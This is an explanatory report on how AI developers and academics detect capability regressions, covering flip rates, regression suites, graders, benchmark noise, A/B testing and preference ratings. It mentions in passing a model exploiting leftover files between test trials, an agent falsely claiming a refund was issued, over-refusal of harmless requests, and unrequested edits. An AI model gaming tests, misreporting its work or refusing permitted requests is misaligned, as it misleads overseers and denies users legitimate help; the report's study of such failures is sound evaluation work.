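# How frontier AI developers test for capability regressions, and how academic safety papers do

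## What is a capability regression, and who checks for one?

A capability regression occurs when an AI model becomes worse, or less reliable, at something it did well before a change. The models here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. The change may be a new model, a rewritten instruction or a safety intervention. A safety intervention is any change a developer makes to reduce harmful behaviour, such as extra training, an edit to the model's internals or a filter around the model.

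Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. Before a release, they compare a candidate model (a trained version they might release) with the version people already use. Academic researchers who propose safety interventions run a similar check on a much smaller scale.

The term comes from software engineering, where a regression occurs when an update breaks a function that used to work. Xie, Lai, Xiong and colleagues applied the term to language models in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021). They found regressions in text-classification models even after very slight changes to training.

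### The layers of a deployed assistant

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has several components, starting with a base model that the developer trains to continue text. Post-training then turns this model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual two steps. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely.

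The developer combines the trained model with a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's first message), settings such as how long the model reasons before answering, and often filters that block harmful requests or replies. Serving software runs all of this on large numbers of chips. A change to any of these parts can make the assistant worse.

The most obvious change that can cause a regression is replacing the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, and counted how often the grade matched a human's. For each set of instructions, they changed only the model. On one dataset, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with one set of instructions, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. Whether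 the newer model was a regression therefore depended on the instructions.

Post-training can change a model's behavior in contexts it was not meant to affect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant for one optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality, although the reward never applied to them. The habit did not show up as a drop in test scores, and although it was minor, a more serious fault could spread the same way.

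Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) includes two examples from the product layer. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium, and users soon reported that the tool seemed less intelligent. In April, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models. Neither change altered the trained models. Anthropic also found that its API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the models, was unaffected, so a researcher who tested the models that way would have found nothing wrong.

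Filters can also cause false refusals, in which a model or filter declines a harmless request. Serving software can fail too. Three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025, according to an Anthropic postmortem quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which gives such bugs more places to arise.

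### Why an average can hide a regression

A new version can score higher than the old one and still fail at things the old one got right. Researchers call each such case a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong:

NFR = Pr(new version wrong | old version right)

Suppose the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 720. The new version may have gained 80 correct answers and lost 60. Average accuracy has risen by two points, yet the negative flip rate is 60/700, or about 8.6%. The same thing happens when engineers revise a prompt without changing the model. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes revisions in which recovered and newly broken examples cancel out, so the average hardly changes.

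Some real updates have improved a model on average while breaking cases the old version got right. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, agreed with human graders more often than its predecessor did, but got wrong 5.7% of the cases its predecessor had graded correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small open models and found that average accuracy rose in every pair. But on a set of short programming problems, the new versions failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old versions had solved, out of 43 to 125 depending on the pair.

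Sheng and Lu found that the old model's confidence predicted fairly well which multiple-choice answers an update would break. On programming problems, it did little better than chance in most pairs of old and new models. Their models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have, so the rates may not carry over. Even so, finding out what an update broke probably requires rerunning the tasks the old model was confident about as well as the ones it was unsure about.

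### Capability evaluations and regression evaluations

An offline evaluation is an automated test that runs on stored tasks, without real users. The following terms come from Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. A task is a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria, and a trial is one attempt at it. A grader scores the attempt, and can be code, another language model or a person.

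The guide separates two kinds of evaluation by purpose. A capability evaluation uses hard tasks to show what a model can newly do, and it should start with a low pass rate so that the team has something to improve. A regression evaluation uses tasks that the model already handles. Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on these, so a decline signals that something has broken. Once an agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) passes a capability evaluation most of the time, the evaluation's tasks can "graduate" into a regression suite that the team runs continuously.

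The high pass rate makes real regressions easier to detect because the score varies less by chance. If each of 500 tasks has a 98% chance of success, luck alone typically moves the total score by about 0.6 percentage points from run to run. If each has a 50% chance, luck moves it by about 2.2 points, so a real two-point drop would be hard to distinguish from chance. However, a suite with a 100% pass rate can't detect improvements.

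Reliability needs a separate calculation, because a model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let *p* be the chance of success in one trial. If the trials are independent, then

- the chance of at least one success in *k* trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*;
- the chance that all *k* trials succeed is *p*^*k*.

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that passes a task 75% of the time. Its chance of passing three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, and its chance of passing at least once in three tries is about 98%. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts cares mostly about the 98% figure, while a company whose agent handles refunds needs the 42% figure. Small losses also compound over repeated trials, so when per-trial success falls from 95% to 90%, the chance of ten successes in a row falls from about 60% to about 35%.

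The 42% applies to a single task that a model has a 75% chance of passing on each attempt, and it does not follow from an average score of 75%. A model that always passes three quarters of its tasks and always fails the rest has the same average, but it has a 75% chance of passing a randomly chosen task three times in a row. A benchmark must run each task more than once to distinguish this model from one that has a 75% chance on each task.

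At Anthropic, dedicated evaluation teams maintain the testing infrastructure, while product teams and subject specialists contribute most of the tasks. Businesses that build on the models also run checks. Descript, whose video editor includes an AI agent, keeps one test suite for measuring quality and another for catching regressions.

### Average ability and the users who lose

A researcher who proposes a safety intervention usually wants to know whether it reduced the model's average ability. This concern is reasonable, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, cites recent research in which improving safety reduced accuracy. A few public benchmarks can give a rough answer.

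The people who decide on a release face the harder question of whether any important group of users would be worse off. Suppose the new version succeeds 20 percentage points less often on a kind of work that 5% of users do, and performs the same for everyone else. Those users may leave, even though average success falls by only one point, which is less than the ordinary noise on a benchmark of 500 tasks that the model passes half the time.

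Something like this happened with Claude Code in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled subscriptions, that cybersecurity professionals had warned about the quality of its code, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". These complaints do not measure how much worse the tool had become for each group, but Anthropic later confirmed three separate faults, each affecting a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic's own evaluations had not reproduced the problems at first.

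The range of checks that developers run suggests that they consider groups of users separately, since many of the checks would be unnecessary if an average were enough. OpenAI's published account of its checks does not put the question in those terms. Developers also sometimes accept that a change will make something worse. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence with much shorter waits, which the company judged worthwhile. It reversed the decision about a month later, after users said they preferred higher intelligence, even with longer waits.

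### From candidate to release

The stages of a typical launch, pieced together mainly from OpenAI's 2025 account, are these:

1. **Offline evaluation:** automated tests on stored tasks.
2. **Vibe check:** OpenAI's informal name for experienced staff talking to a candidate model and judging how it behaves.
3. **Safety evaluation:** tests of whether the candidate assists with harm or mishandles high-stakes requests.
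4. **A/B test:** a trial in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the developer compares their behaviour with that of users on the old one.
5. **Launch review:** the decision, by named people or a committee, whether to release the candidate.
6. **Rollout and monitoring:** release to users, often in steps, while staff watch usage and feedback.
7. **Rollback:** a return to the earlier version if something has gone wrong.

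The sequence of testing stages varies among companies. Google said it may start with internal testing, move on to trusted outside testers and then open a model to a small portion of its users (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Passing every stage doesn't guarantee a good release. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it in April 2025.

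Developers also compare versions side by side. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one version's answer. Other methods use production traffic, the real requests users send to a deployed product, without exposing anyone to the new version. In a shadow deployment, engineers run a new component on production traffic and record its decisions without acting on them. In a deployment simulation, they regenerate the next reply in past user conversations with a candidate model to predict how that model will behave after release.

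### What outsiders can know

The most detailed evidence on company practice comes from postmortems, the accounts that companies publish after something has gone wrong. They list dates, causes and the checks that missed the fault. They are a biased sample, because companies rarely publish explanations of regressions they caught before launch. The company that made the mistake also chooses what to include.

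System cards, the documents that accompany major new models, appear more regularly but cover less. OpenAI uses them to describe safety testing for big launches. It has published less about smaller updates, and conceded that its release notes for the April 2025 update did not contain enough information about what had changed. Company papers and engineering guides explain methods, often candidly, but Anthropic's guide to evaluations is advice for people who build agents, not a record of how Anthropic approved any particular model. Press interviews can reveal how insiders saw a decision, but they usually rely on one or two people. Some press coverage adds little independent confirmation. For instance, InfoQ's report on the 2025 bugs is based on Anthropic's own postmortem.

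Wan and colleagues scored 13 developers and found that 12 disclosed evaluations of their model's capabilities, but only two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat them. None of the 13 disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell how much of a score reflects memory. Published results are also hard to compare. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathered 101,843 results for 5,816 models, documents inconsistent reporting across leaderboards, papers, model cards and company blogs.

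Developers keep the full task lists and pass marks for their internal suites private. Seven of the 13 developers publish risk thresholds, but these set the level of danger at which a company would hold a model back or test it further, and do not cover lost ability. OpenAI names broad categories of offline evaluation, such as mathematics, coding and chat performance, but does not list the datasets or the scores a candidate must reach. Anthropic recommends a pass rate near 100% for regression suites, but does not state how far below that a candidate may fall before someone stops the launch.

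## What do developers' internal test suites contain?

Developers have described parts of how they build and use their private test suites. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents gives the fullest account of method. It includes some statements about what the company did for its own products, which are better evidence of practice inside a frontier company than the guide's general advice. System cards and similar reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google give examples of individual tests.

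### Where the tasks come from

Anthropic advises a team to begin with the checks its members already make by hand before each release. The team should then turn user-reported failures from its bug tracker and support queue into tasks, giving priority to those that affect users most. Twenty to fifty simple tasks are enough at first, because early changes to a product tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. More tasks can come from product requirements. Anthropic often builds features as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months, and reruns the matching tests when a new model arrives to see which bets were right.

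Anthropic's engineers at first changed Claude Code quickly in response to feedback from employees and outside users. They later added tests for narrow behaviours such as concision and file edits, and then for more complex ones such as over-engineering (building more than the user asked for).

Coding tests that check only whether code works can miss over-engineering, in which a model does more than the task requires. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, therefore fails any solution that changes files outside the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 scored slightly above its predecessor, Fable 5, at low and medium reasoning effort but below it at higher effort. Fable 5.1's code passed more of the correctness checks at higher effort, but its score was lower because it more often made small edits that nobody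 had requested, such as a comment in a neighbouring file.

Tests of a behaviour also need cases where the model should not show that behaviour. When Anthropic built web search for Claude.ai, its chat product, the team wanted the model to research thoroughly when necessary without searching for things it already knew. If the tests had included only questions that need a search, a model that searched every time would have scored perfectly. So the team included both questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

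Anthropic tests refusals in the same two-sided way, with harmful and harmless requests in the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the Claude.ai system prompt, the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests rose to 99.53%, but the model also refused 0.34% of the harmless requests. Testing only harmful requests would have missed this small increase in refusals of harmless ones. The increase can also be larger. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

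### Tests from production traffic

Some tests are based on real user conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "Production Benchmarks", sets of conversations that represent difficult cases from production traffic. They measure how often a response stays within OpenAI's safety policies. Another test uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a factual error. OpenAI counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. The company also reruns jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) from earlier rounds of testing.

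These tests can show whether old faults have gone away, but they are poor at finding new ones. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally, and the factuality test consists of conversations in which an earlier model had probably made a mistake. A new model can hardly do worse than its predecessor on the predecessor's own failures. OpenAI makes a similar point about a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It expected older models to do badly on these prompts because attackers had written them to defeat those models. To find a regression, a developer also needs a sample of requests that the old model handled well.

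Anthropic's test of its cybersecurity filter is closer to such a sample. Staff took a general mixture of cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those patching a known flaw. They measured how much of this work the filter would block. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5's, but more than Claude Opus 5's. Because nobody had chosen the sessions for their failures, the test would have detected a filter that had become worse for defenders.

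Companies that build products on the models run similar tests. Cursor, which sells a programming tool, draws the tasks in its CursorBench from its own staff's work and from outside traffic, and runs them in the same software its customers use. This comes close to measuring how a change of model would affect those customers, although an overall score can still hide worse performance for some of them.

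### How graders score an attempt

Anthropic's guide describes three kinds of grader. Code is fast, cheap and consistent, but it may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A language model can grade open-ended work, but its grades vary and someone has to check them against human grades. Human experts set the standard for the other two, but they are too slow and expensive to grade everything.

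A single task often needs more than one grader. In the guide's example of a customer-service agent handling a refund, code checks the company's records to confirm that the refund went through and the support ticket is closed. A language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The records check is necessary because an agent may tell a customer it has issued a refund when it hasn't. The team can require every grader to pass the attempt, or combine their scores and set a threshold.

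Anthropic recommends grading an agent's result rather than its exact steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test designers did not foresee. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on a public benchmark after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. For model graders, Anthropic suggests using a separate grader for each quality and letting each one answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

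A grader can also have a bias that makes an improvement look like a regression. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, scores answers against a list of criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn points. OpenAI corrects for this by lowering the scores of answers above 2,000 characters and raising those of shorter ones. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average answer shrank from 2,313 to 1,764 characters. The raw score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, while the corrected score rose from 56.5 to 57.0. The correction therefore determined whether the newer model appeared to have become worse at health advice, and a different penalty could have changed the result.

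Suites also use a fixed set of tasks to track latency (how long users wait), error rates, cost per task and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes). These can get worse while accuracy stays the same. For Claude's browser extension, Anthropic wrote tests to check whether the agent chose the right way to read a page. Extracting the text is more efficient for summarising Wikipedia, but a screenshot uses fewer tokens on a crowded Amazon page. Either approach might complete the task, so a test that checked only for success would miss a model that had started to choose the slower or more expensive one.

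### Repeated trials and reading transcripts

When developers run a task several times, each trial should start from a clean environment. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. Leftover files can raise a score even when the model has not improved.

According to the September 2026 system card, Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, with 15 attempts per task (990 in all). The standard error, the typical chance variation in the score, was still between 1.6 and 2 percentage points. On a related set of 70 scientific tasks, it was 3.5 to 4.5 points despite a similar number of attempts. A given model solved two thirds of those tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Most of the uncertainty therefore came from which tasks were in the set,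 and more attempts at the same tasks would have reduced it only a little.

This second kind of uncertainty matters less when a developer compares two versions on the same tasks. A task that both versions nearly always solve, or nearly always fail, adds little noise to the difference between their scores. A developer can therefore detect a smaller regression by comparing results task by task than by comparing two overall scores with their separate error margins.

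Scores also depend on whether the tasks are fair. Anthropic built software for viewing transcripts, the full records of a model's trials, and its staff read them regularly. The company does not take a score at face value until someone has examined the test in detail and read some of the transcripts. When staff read Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, they found that some solutions had failed because they were more thorough than the tests allowed, for example by checking inputs and reporting errors. Anthropic finds that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. The guide recommends that a team keep a working solution for each task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts a correct answer.

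### Upkeep and ownership

A capability test that models already pass can still detect regressions, but developers may stop publishing its score. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra drops two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads) because recent models have saturated them. Dropping them makes sense in a report about progress, but outsiders can no longer use those scores to spot a regression.

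After trying several arrangements, Anthropic split the work between a central evaluation group and the product teams, who also run the tests themselves. The guide encourages product managers, customer-success managers and salespeople to contribute tasks, because they know what customers expect and Claude Code can now write the necessary code for them. A central team alone might not know which small failures would make a particular group of customers leave.

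Changing a suite also creates work, because old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. In one Anthropic test, an automated attacker tries to get past Claude's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic removed two broken tasks from this test, added seven, replaced the model that checks for cheating and standardised on eight runs per model. It then reran the test on four models, three of them already released. Without those reruns, the difference in scores between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 would have reflected changes to the test as well as to the model.

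Developers also do not always test a change on their whole suite. The line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's system prompt in April 2026 had passed several weeks of testing, but on a narrower set of evaluations than the one that later showed it made performance worse. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad suite on each model for every change to that prompt.

### When the score changes and the model does not

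The computing environment an agent works in affects how well it does. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark. Staff ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings for computing resources, ranging from strict limits to none. The strictest setting stopped any task that exceeded the benchmark's recommended amounts, even for a moment. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

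Loosening the limit made the test more reliable and, beyond a certain point, easier. Raising it to three times the recommended amount cut the share of tasks that crashed for infrastructure reasons from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

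The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks are bug reports from real software projects. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic concludes that differences of less than 3 points on public leaderboards deserve scepticism unless the testers used matching set-ups. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has since fixed much of the problem by allowing more time and, for some tasks, more memory and processing power. A developer that compares two of its own models can remove most of this error by holding the hardware constant, but it could still mistake the effects of a busy or faulty cluster for a regression.

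The software around the model, often called a scaffold, can matter much more than the hardware. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it. The benchmark's maintainers at Princeton report in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that, with the same model, replacing their standard scaffold with Claude Code raised the score to 78%, and correcting faults in nine tasks raised it to 95%.

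Several of the faults were hard to foresee. The maintainers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results, to allow for rounding and random variation. If all three results were identical, the range was a single value, so a tiny difference in the decimals counted as an error. Some task descriptions were ambiguous, and the grader rejected answers based on valid interpretations. One task had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The maintainers had not noticed most of these faults when the best agents scored around 20%, because few attempts got far enough for the faults to matter.

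The choice of scaffold can make a newer model appear to have regressed. With the standard scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 42% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 51%, an apparent loss of nine points. With Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored 42% and Opus 4.5 scored 78%, according to Princeton's results page *Claude Code*. Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench run also cost less with Claude Code, at $87 compared with the $169 listed for the standard scaffold on the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. The maintainers don't know why the scaffold made such a difference. They suggest that the newer models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that detailed instructions which helped weaker models now get in the way. In either case, a developer should test a candidate model in the product its users will have, and customers with an older scaffold may see a loss that the developer's tests don't show.

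Faulty tasks are common even in well-known benchmarks. Before testing Fable 5.1, Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the 71 problem statements in a physics benchmark. It also excluded 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its behaviour, because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that in some tasks in its own benchmark, agents were instructed to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it. As a result, models that followed the instructions scored worse than models that ignored them.

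Errors also reach published reports. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after releasing the system card, because it had misconfigured the test. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a change to how one benchmark was graded, but the company ran the benchmark before the change was in place.

### The problem of many tests

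Even if every test is sound, a large suite will produce false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 200 independent tests on a candidate that is exactly as good as the old model, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a score drop large enough to be flagged. The developer should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. The chance of getting none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

The obvious remedy is a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by the number of tests gives 0.025% per test, which reduces the chance of even one false alarm in the whole suite to about 5%. But a stricter threshold misses more real regressions. Suppose each version makes 1,800 independent attempts on each test and passes about 90% of them, so that the measured difference between the two has a standard error of about one percentage point. For a test on which the candidate really has become three points worse, the trade-off is roughly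 as follows:

| Chance of a false alarm per test | Measured drop that triggers a flag | Expected false alarms in 200 unchanged tests | Chance of catching a real three-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 points | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 2.3 points | 2 | 75% |
| 0.025% | 3.5 points | 0.05 | 32% |

If ten of the 200 abilities had really dropped by three points, the developer would catch about nine of them with the loosest threshold and about three with the strictest. The developer would need about 2.6 times as many attempts on every test to catch nine with the strictest threshold.

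Using the loose threshold first and then rerunning only the flagged tests with fresh attempts takes less compute. If a test must fail both times, the expected number of false alarms falls from ten to 0.5, and the chance of catching a real three-point drop is still about 83%. This works only if the second run is independent of the first. A faulty grader or a shortage of memory would probably produce the same false alarm twice, so someone still has to read the transcripts.

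Real tests are not independent either. A model that starts giving shorter answers may lose points on dozens of tests at once. False alarms still average ten per launch, but they come in clusters, so one launch may have very few and the next may have thirty. A reviewer who expects about ten could mistake a cluster of false alarms for a serious regression, or dismiss a real regression as a cluster. Anthropic warns in its guide that teams without tests can't distinguish regressions from noise, but the guide gives no rule for handling many tests at once.

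Some declines in published results are hard to interpret. In the summary table of Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Fable 5.1 scores below Fable 5 on two of 14 results, including a drop from 63.3% to 62.1% on a version of HealthBench for clinicians. The table has no error margins, so the drop could be a small regression or chance. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful requests that combine text and images, but that the difference is not statistically significant. Astra could still be worse at handling such requests, because a small test can easily miss a real decline.

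### How much each company discloses

OpenAI and Anthropic disclose the most about where their tests come from. The tests they describe as drawn from production traffic mainly cover safety, factual errors and false refusals. Neither company describes a similar sample of ordinary successful work, such as spreadsheets or translations, which would be the most direct check for lost ability. They may well have one, since OpenAI said in 2025 that its offline evaluations include "general usefulness" and serve as a proxy for how useful a model is to users.

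OpenAI also warns readers not to compare scores across system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Each card gives updated scores for a few recent models, which is reasonable for judging one release but makes a slow decline hard for outsiders to see. A model family could lose one point in each of five releases without any single loss standing out.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) uses private and public benchmarks and compares the model with its predecessor where it can. False refusals fell from 8.0% to 4.8% on a public test and from 11.0% to 5.7% on a cybersecurity test. Several other tests can't reveal a regression because the report has no score for the earlier model. Meta also removes refusals before calculating scores. This gives a clearer estimate of what the model can do, but a model that had begun to refuse ordinary requests could keep the same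 capability score. The separate false-refusal tests are needed to detect such a change, but they cover only certain kinds of request. Meta's summary scorecards do not identify any test as coming from production traffic.

Google discloses less about its internal results. *Gemini*, its paper on the first Gemini models, separates the tests that developers use during training from "assurance evaluations", which a group outside the model team runs at major milestones. The model team never sees the assurance data and receives only general findings, which makes it harder to train a model to the test, deliberately or by accident. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, a short document on a model's testing and limits. A spokesperson said that both kinds of evaluation had taken place before the release, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent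 violation* (2025). The card that followed was six pages long, and an AI governance expert quoted in Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* called its information on safety evaluations "meager".

Later cards compare models directly but leave out the scores being compared. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and its card for Gemini 3.7 Flash give results for "some" internal safety evaluations, including tone and unjustified refusals. They report each result as a percentage increase or decrease from an earlier model, and refer to an earlier card for the method. Without the starting level, a reader can't tell how much a change matters. A two-point increase in unjustified refusals would triple a rate of 1% but would hardly be noticeable at 20%.

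## How do live traffic tests and preference comparisons choose between versions?

An A/B test compares versions on whatever people happen to ask and judges them by how those people react. It can therefore cover tasks that nobody thought to include in an offline suite. Developers also use side-by-side comparisons, in which one person sees each version's answer to the same prompt and picks the better one.

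### An A/B test from assignment to decision

A candidate may have to beat many others before it reaches an A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, describes how OpenAI chose candidates for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes, and the company gave some users the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations.

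In a standard test, software randomly assigns each account to a version and keeps it on that version, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. Assigning each message separately would mix both versions in one conversation, and a poor reply from one could lower the other's rating. OpenAI describes its test groups only as a small number of users and does not explain how it samples them.

OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Anthropic lists retention (whether users come back) and task completion as typical measures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. The company had begun tracking usage closely in early 2023, which some staff found controversial.

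Usage is harder to interpret than a rating. Someone who sends more messages may be enjoying the product, or may be repeating a question because the first answer was wrong. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. But when OpenAI and MIT had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already unhappy may have used it more, but the result makes it hard to treat every increase in usage as an improvement.

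A test also needs guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse even if the main metric improves. For a chatbot, these might include waiting time, error rates, cost and false refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their guardrails or the limits they set.

To pass a guardrail, a test must rule out a decline larger than the developer will tolerate. Finding no statistically significant decline is not enough. Suppose 2% of ratings are now thumbs-down, and the developer will tolerate a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points. The test shows a rise of 0.02 points. With 30,000 ratings for each version, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.24. The change is not significant, but the true rise could be more than twice the limit. If the test showed the same rise with 315,000 ratings for each version, the interval would end at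 a rise of about 0.09 points, which is below the limit, and the candidate would pass.

Anthropic says A/B tests take days or weeks to reach significance. Running them for whole weeks works best because people ask different things at weekends. If engineers check the results ten times at even intervals and stop the first time they meet the 5% significance threshold, the chance of a false positive rises to about 19%. They can avoid this by fixing the test's length in advance or using a stricter threshold at each check.

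At the end of a live traffic test, the developer knows which version did better on each measure but often not why, which Anthropic notes is hard to work out without reading the transcripts. The test also exposes users assigned to the candidate to any harmful fault before it can reveal that fault to the developer.

### How many ratings a test needs

Suppose 2.0% of ratings for the old version are thumbs-down, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 2.1%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The number of ratings needed for each version is

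n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two thumbs-down rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.021, n is about 315,000 ratings per version, or 630,000 in total. If p₂ were 0.030, n would be only about 3,800 per version. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed.

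The formula assumes independent ratings, but one annoyed user may leave several. If each rater leaves five ratings with a correlation of 0.2 between them, each version needs 1.8 times as many ratings, or about 567,000.

Users don't rate most replies. Suppose they rate one reply in 100 and each user receives 20 replies a week. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, so a test on 1% of them, split evenly between two versions, would have produced 1.6 million ratings a week and collected enough for the basic calculation in about three days. A test on all users of a product with 100,000 weekly users, split the same way, would need more than seven months. A university study with 1,000 participants would collect about 200 ratings a week.

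On the same assumptions, a rise of 0.1 points across all of ChatGPT would mean 160,000 extra thumbs-down a week, so even a change that small is worth finding. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) also says that small improvements to the default model matter because hundreds of millions of people use it every day.

Even a very large company has less data on particular groups of users. If 5% of ratings come from people doing one kind of work, detecting a rise among them takes 20 times as many total ratings as detecting the same rise across all users. A developer whose test is only large enough to detect changes across all users could therefore miss a regression that affects only this group.

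### Win rates and the ratings built on them

Side-by-side comparisons need fewer judgements because both versions answer the same prompt. If the versions are equally good, each should win 50% of the time. At the same 5% significance level and 80% power, telling a true win rate of 52% from 50% takes about 4,900 comparisons, while telling 70% from 50% takes about 47. Ties do not count towards these totals, so if a third of comparisons are ties, the 52% case needs about 7,350.

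Win rates become harder to use when there are many models, because beating a weak opponent means less than beating a strong one. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each model a rating R. On the scale familiar from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Bradley-Terry model finds the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Elo uses the same curve to convert rating differences into win probabilities, but it adjusts ratings after each match, so the order of the matches affects the result. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two anonymous answers, began with Elo and later switched to Bradley-Terry.

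Small rating differences correspond to small preferences. A lead of about 14 points means a win rate of 52%, and a 31-point lead means a win rate of about 54%.

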